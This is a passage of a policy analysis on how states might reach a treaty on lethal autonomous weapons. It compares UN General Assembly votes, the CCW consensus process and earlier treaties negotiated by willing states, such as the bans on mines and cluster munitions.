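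Stop Killer Robots was disappointed that members had neither launched negotiations nor ordered more informal consultations. It called the resolution a modest approach meant to show support for the expert group, which seems fair. The 21 states that proposed the UN General Assembly draft included six of the seven that would ask for a one-year negotiation in October 2026, so they probably held back for tactical reasons. A resolution that openly competed with the Geneva talks would have lost votes and given Russia an argument against the text the expert group was about to finish.

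The next General Assembly vote came in late October 2026. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports support close to that in earlier votes. The ICRC had asked states to use that year's resolution to reaffirm the urgency of beginning negotiations. The decision on a mandate remained with the CCW parties, who removed the word "negotiate" a month later.

A government can support completing a text in Geneva because it prefers Geneva, so these majorities are weak evidence of how many states would vote to open negotiations in New York. Even if a third of the roughly 130 states that have supported a binding instrument stayed away from a vote on a mandate, the rest could still win it, but they could not make the military powers attend the negotiations.

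The treaty banning nuclear weapons is the clearest example. The Assembly voted in December 2016 to open negotiations, the conference could decide by vote, and 122 states adopted the text in July 2017 after about four weeks of meetings. No nuclear-armed state took part and none has joined. The American attitude to UN talks on military technology suggests that a conference on LAWS would face a similar boycott. In 2025 the United States opposed a separate resolution on military AI that it had supported the year before, although the resolution led only to a three-day informal exchange. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* quotes the US warning about "creating a global governance regime" that would impose central control on the technology and on American forces.

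### The Arms Trade Treaty

The General Assembly can also adopt a text that negotiators have finished, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international transfers of conventional weapons. Five days after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the treaty on 28 March 2013, the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions, including those of Russia, China and India. The treaty entered into force in December 2014 and now has more than 110 parties, including China, which joined in 2020. The United States signed it in 2013 but never ratified it, and announced in 2019 that it did not intend to.

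This precedent appeals to supporters of a LAWS treaty because the years spent seeking consensus were not wasted. But the 2013 conference had a complete draft treaty, with provisions on ratification and entry into force. The three governments that blocked it were isolated, and the United States supported it. The September elements are not a treaty, and the two states that most resisted a binding mandate in November have two of the world's largest arsenals.

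The expert group could still produce a complete text in 2027 and 2028. Whether it would be worth putting to a vote depends on what the group cuts to keep the sceptics on board. In 2013 the objection came once the text was ready, but supporters of a LAWS treaty think their text was weakened mostly before that stage, through a series of small changes. If Russia spent two years weakening the text and then blocked it anyway, a vote would rescue little of what supporters wanted.

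### Treaties that willing states made by themselves

States can write a treaty outside the CCW without anyone's permission. One government has to offer to lead and host the meetings, and the participating states choose their own rules. States have done this twice, for landmines and cluster munitions, after CCW talks fell short of what they wanted.

In May 1996 the CCW parties tightened their protocol on mines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a ban. They adopted the text in Oslo in September 1997, and 122 states signed it in December. The Oslo conference could decide by a two-thirds vote, so the United States could not block the text alone when the others refused its requests for exceptions, including one for the Korean peninsula. The United States did not sign.

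In November 2006, the CCW's Third Review Conference failed to agree on negotiating a ban on cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bomblets over a wide area. Norway brought willing states together in February 2007, and 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin on 30 May 2008. To participate fully in Dublin, a state first had to endorse a declaration setting out the aim of the talks, so governments that opposed a ban could observe but not weaken the text.

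The United States had opposed negotiating on cluster munitions in the CCW, but changed its position in 2007, once the Norwegian process had begun. The resulting draft protocol would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed many newer ones. At the Fourth Review Conference in November 2011, about 50 states, most of them members or signatories of the 2008 treaty, used the consensus rule to block the protocol because it would have given legal cover to weapons the treaty had just banned.

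Opponents of the weak protocol protected their standard, but the countries with most of the world's cluster munitions were left with no treaty limits specific to those weapons. The protocol would have removed some old stocks from their arsenals, but it would also have made the newer weapons look acceptable. Whether opposing it was the right choice depends on how one weighs those two effects.

The table compares the four treaties that delegates and campaigners mention most often as precedents.

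| Subject and year | How states made it | Parties, roughly | Main military powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | CCW protocol, by consensus | 110 | The United States, Russia, China and India are all parties |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Willing states, led by Canada | 160 | All four are outside |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Willing states, led by Norway | 110 | All four are outside |
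| Arms trade, 2013 | UN conference, then a General Assembly vote | More than 110 | Only China is a party |

The protocol on blinding lasers has by far the best membership among the military powers. It is weaker evidence for consensus than it looks, because the Pentagon had already renounced lasers designed to blind people a few weeks before the parties adopted the protocol in October 1995. The protocol therefore put into law a change of policy that had already happened. Neither the United States nor Russia has made a similar change on LAWS.

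### What leaving the CCW would gain and lose

Russia said in 2023 that the first General Assembly resolution was an attempt to undermine what the CCW had created, and in September 2026 it called discussion in other forums counterproductive. This objection is not very persuasive coming from Russia, because it sees no case for new rules in any forum and so is unlikely to be worried that another forum would produce worse ones.

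South Africa made a better version of the argument at the same meeting. It wanted a clear negotiating mandate but warned against moving the subject out of the CCW, because parallel forums could deepen divisions between states. According to the United Nations transcript, South Korea thought the work would be effective only with all the major states involved, and Japan valued the CCW because those states already take part. These objections matter because a separate treaty would need states like South Africa. But South Africa spoke before the November conference refused the mandate it wanted, and it may since have become more open to alternatives.

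The campaign group Stop Killer Robots told states that the exact route to a treaty was "less important than starting the process itself". It said that if some states would not join, those that still valued international law had to go ahead without them, and that one year of negotiations would be enough.

This view is right about speed but gives too little weight to the route, which largely decides which states end up bound. Supporters of leaving the consensus talks usually answer that a treaty can influence states outside it. The record on mines and cluster munitions gives them some support. Members of the two treaties have destroyed tens of millions of mines and nearly all the cluster munitions they declared. Outsiders felt some pressure too. American policy on mines moved close to the mine treaty in 2014, away from it in 2020 and back again in 2022. But in 2023 the United States began sending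 cluster munitions to Ukraine, and in 2024 it approved sending anti-personnel mines as well, while Russia has used both weapons there extensively. The treaties seem to have restrained outsiders when those states had little to lose by holding back.

Treaties negotiated outside consensus-based talks have also lost members. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then left the mine ban treaty between December 2025 and February 2026, citing the threat from Russia. Four of those five had abstained on the 2024 resolution on LAWS. If Russia stayed out of a LAWS treaty, joining would limit their use of a weapon they might need against Russia, so they would probably decline. For the same reason, Ukraine may not support such a treaty, even though it is open to a CCW protocol.

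Autonomy also makes a weapon harder to stigmatize. An aid worker can photograph an unexploded bomblet and trace its maker, but after a drone strike it may be impossible to tell whether a pilot or software chose the target. A state outside the treaty could therefore ignore the standard and deny having done so. A ban on LAWS that target people would be easier to explain to the public than limits on search areas and time, but not much easier to check.

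Still, a separate treaty could affect more than just states without the weapons. Several of the countries pressing for negotiations, including Brazil, Norway and Switzerland, have arms industries. If they joined, their companies would have to design for the treaty's rules and might want foreign partners to do the same. Armies that train and fight alongside members would need to know which systems their partners could use. The treaty on cluster munitions has a clause on joint operations with non-member states, and NATO members would want a similar one here. These effects would be modest, and smaller still without Britain, France and Germany.

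How much supporters would lose by negotiating a treaty outside the CCW also depends on what the CCW would otherwise produce. If Russia and the United States would accept a binding protocol by 2030, a treaty without them in 2028 might be the worse choice. If the two countries never will, supporters would mainly lose the chance to keep arguing with them, and could keep even that, since members of a separate treaty could stay in the CCW's expert group. The cluster munitions talks suggest that negotiations outside the CCW can even make sceptical states more willing to negotiate within it, though for weaker rules.

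Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, says in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) that the most committed states are increasingly prepared to work outside the CCW if it remains blocked. He expects their decision on whether to start a process like Norway's to depend on what the group achieves in 2027 and 2028 and on whether the majority has the political will to act.

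Waiting until 2028 is reasonable if supporters use the time. They could draft the missing treaty provisions, find a government willing to host (Austria, which held a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna in 2024, is an obvious candidate), and ask privately which states would send an Article 8 letter. They would also have to decide in advance which cuts to the text they will not accept. In September 2026 they accepted many cuts to save the consensus, and they would face the same pressure in 2028 without another route ready.
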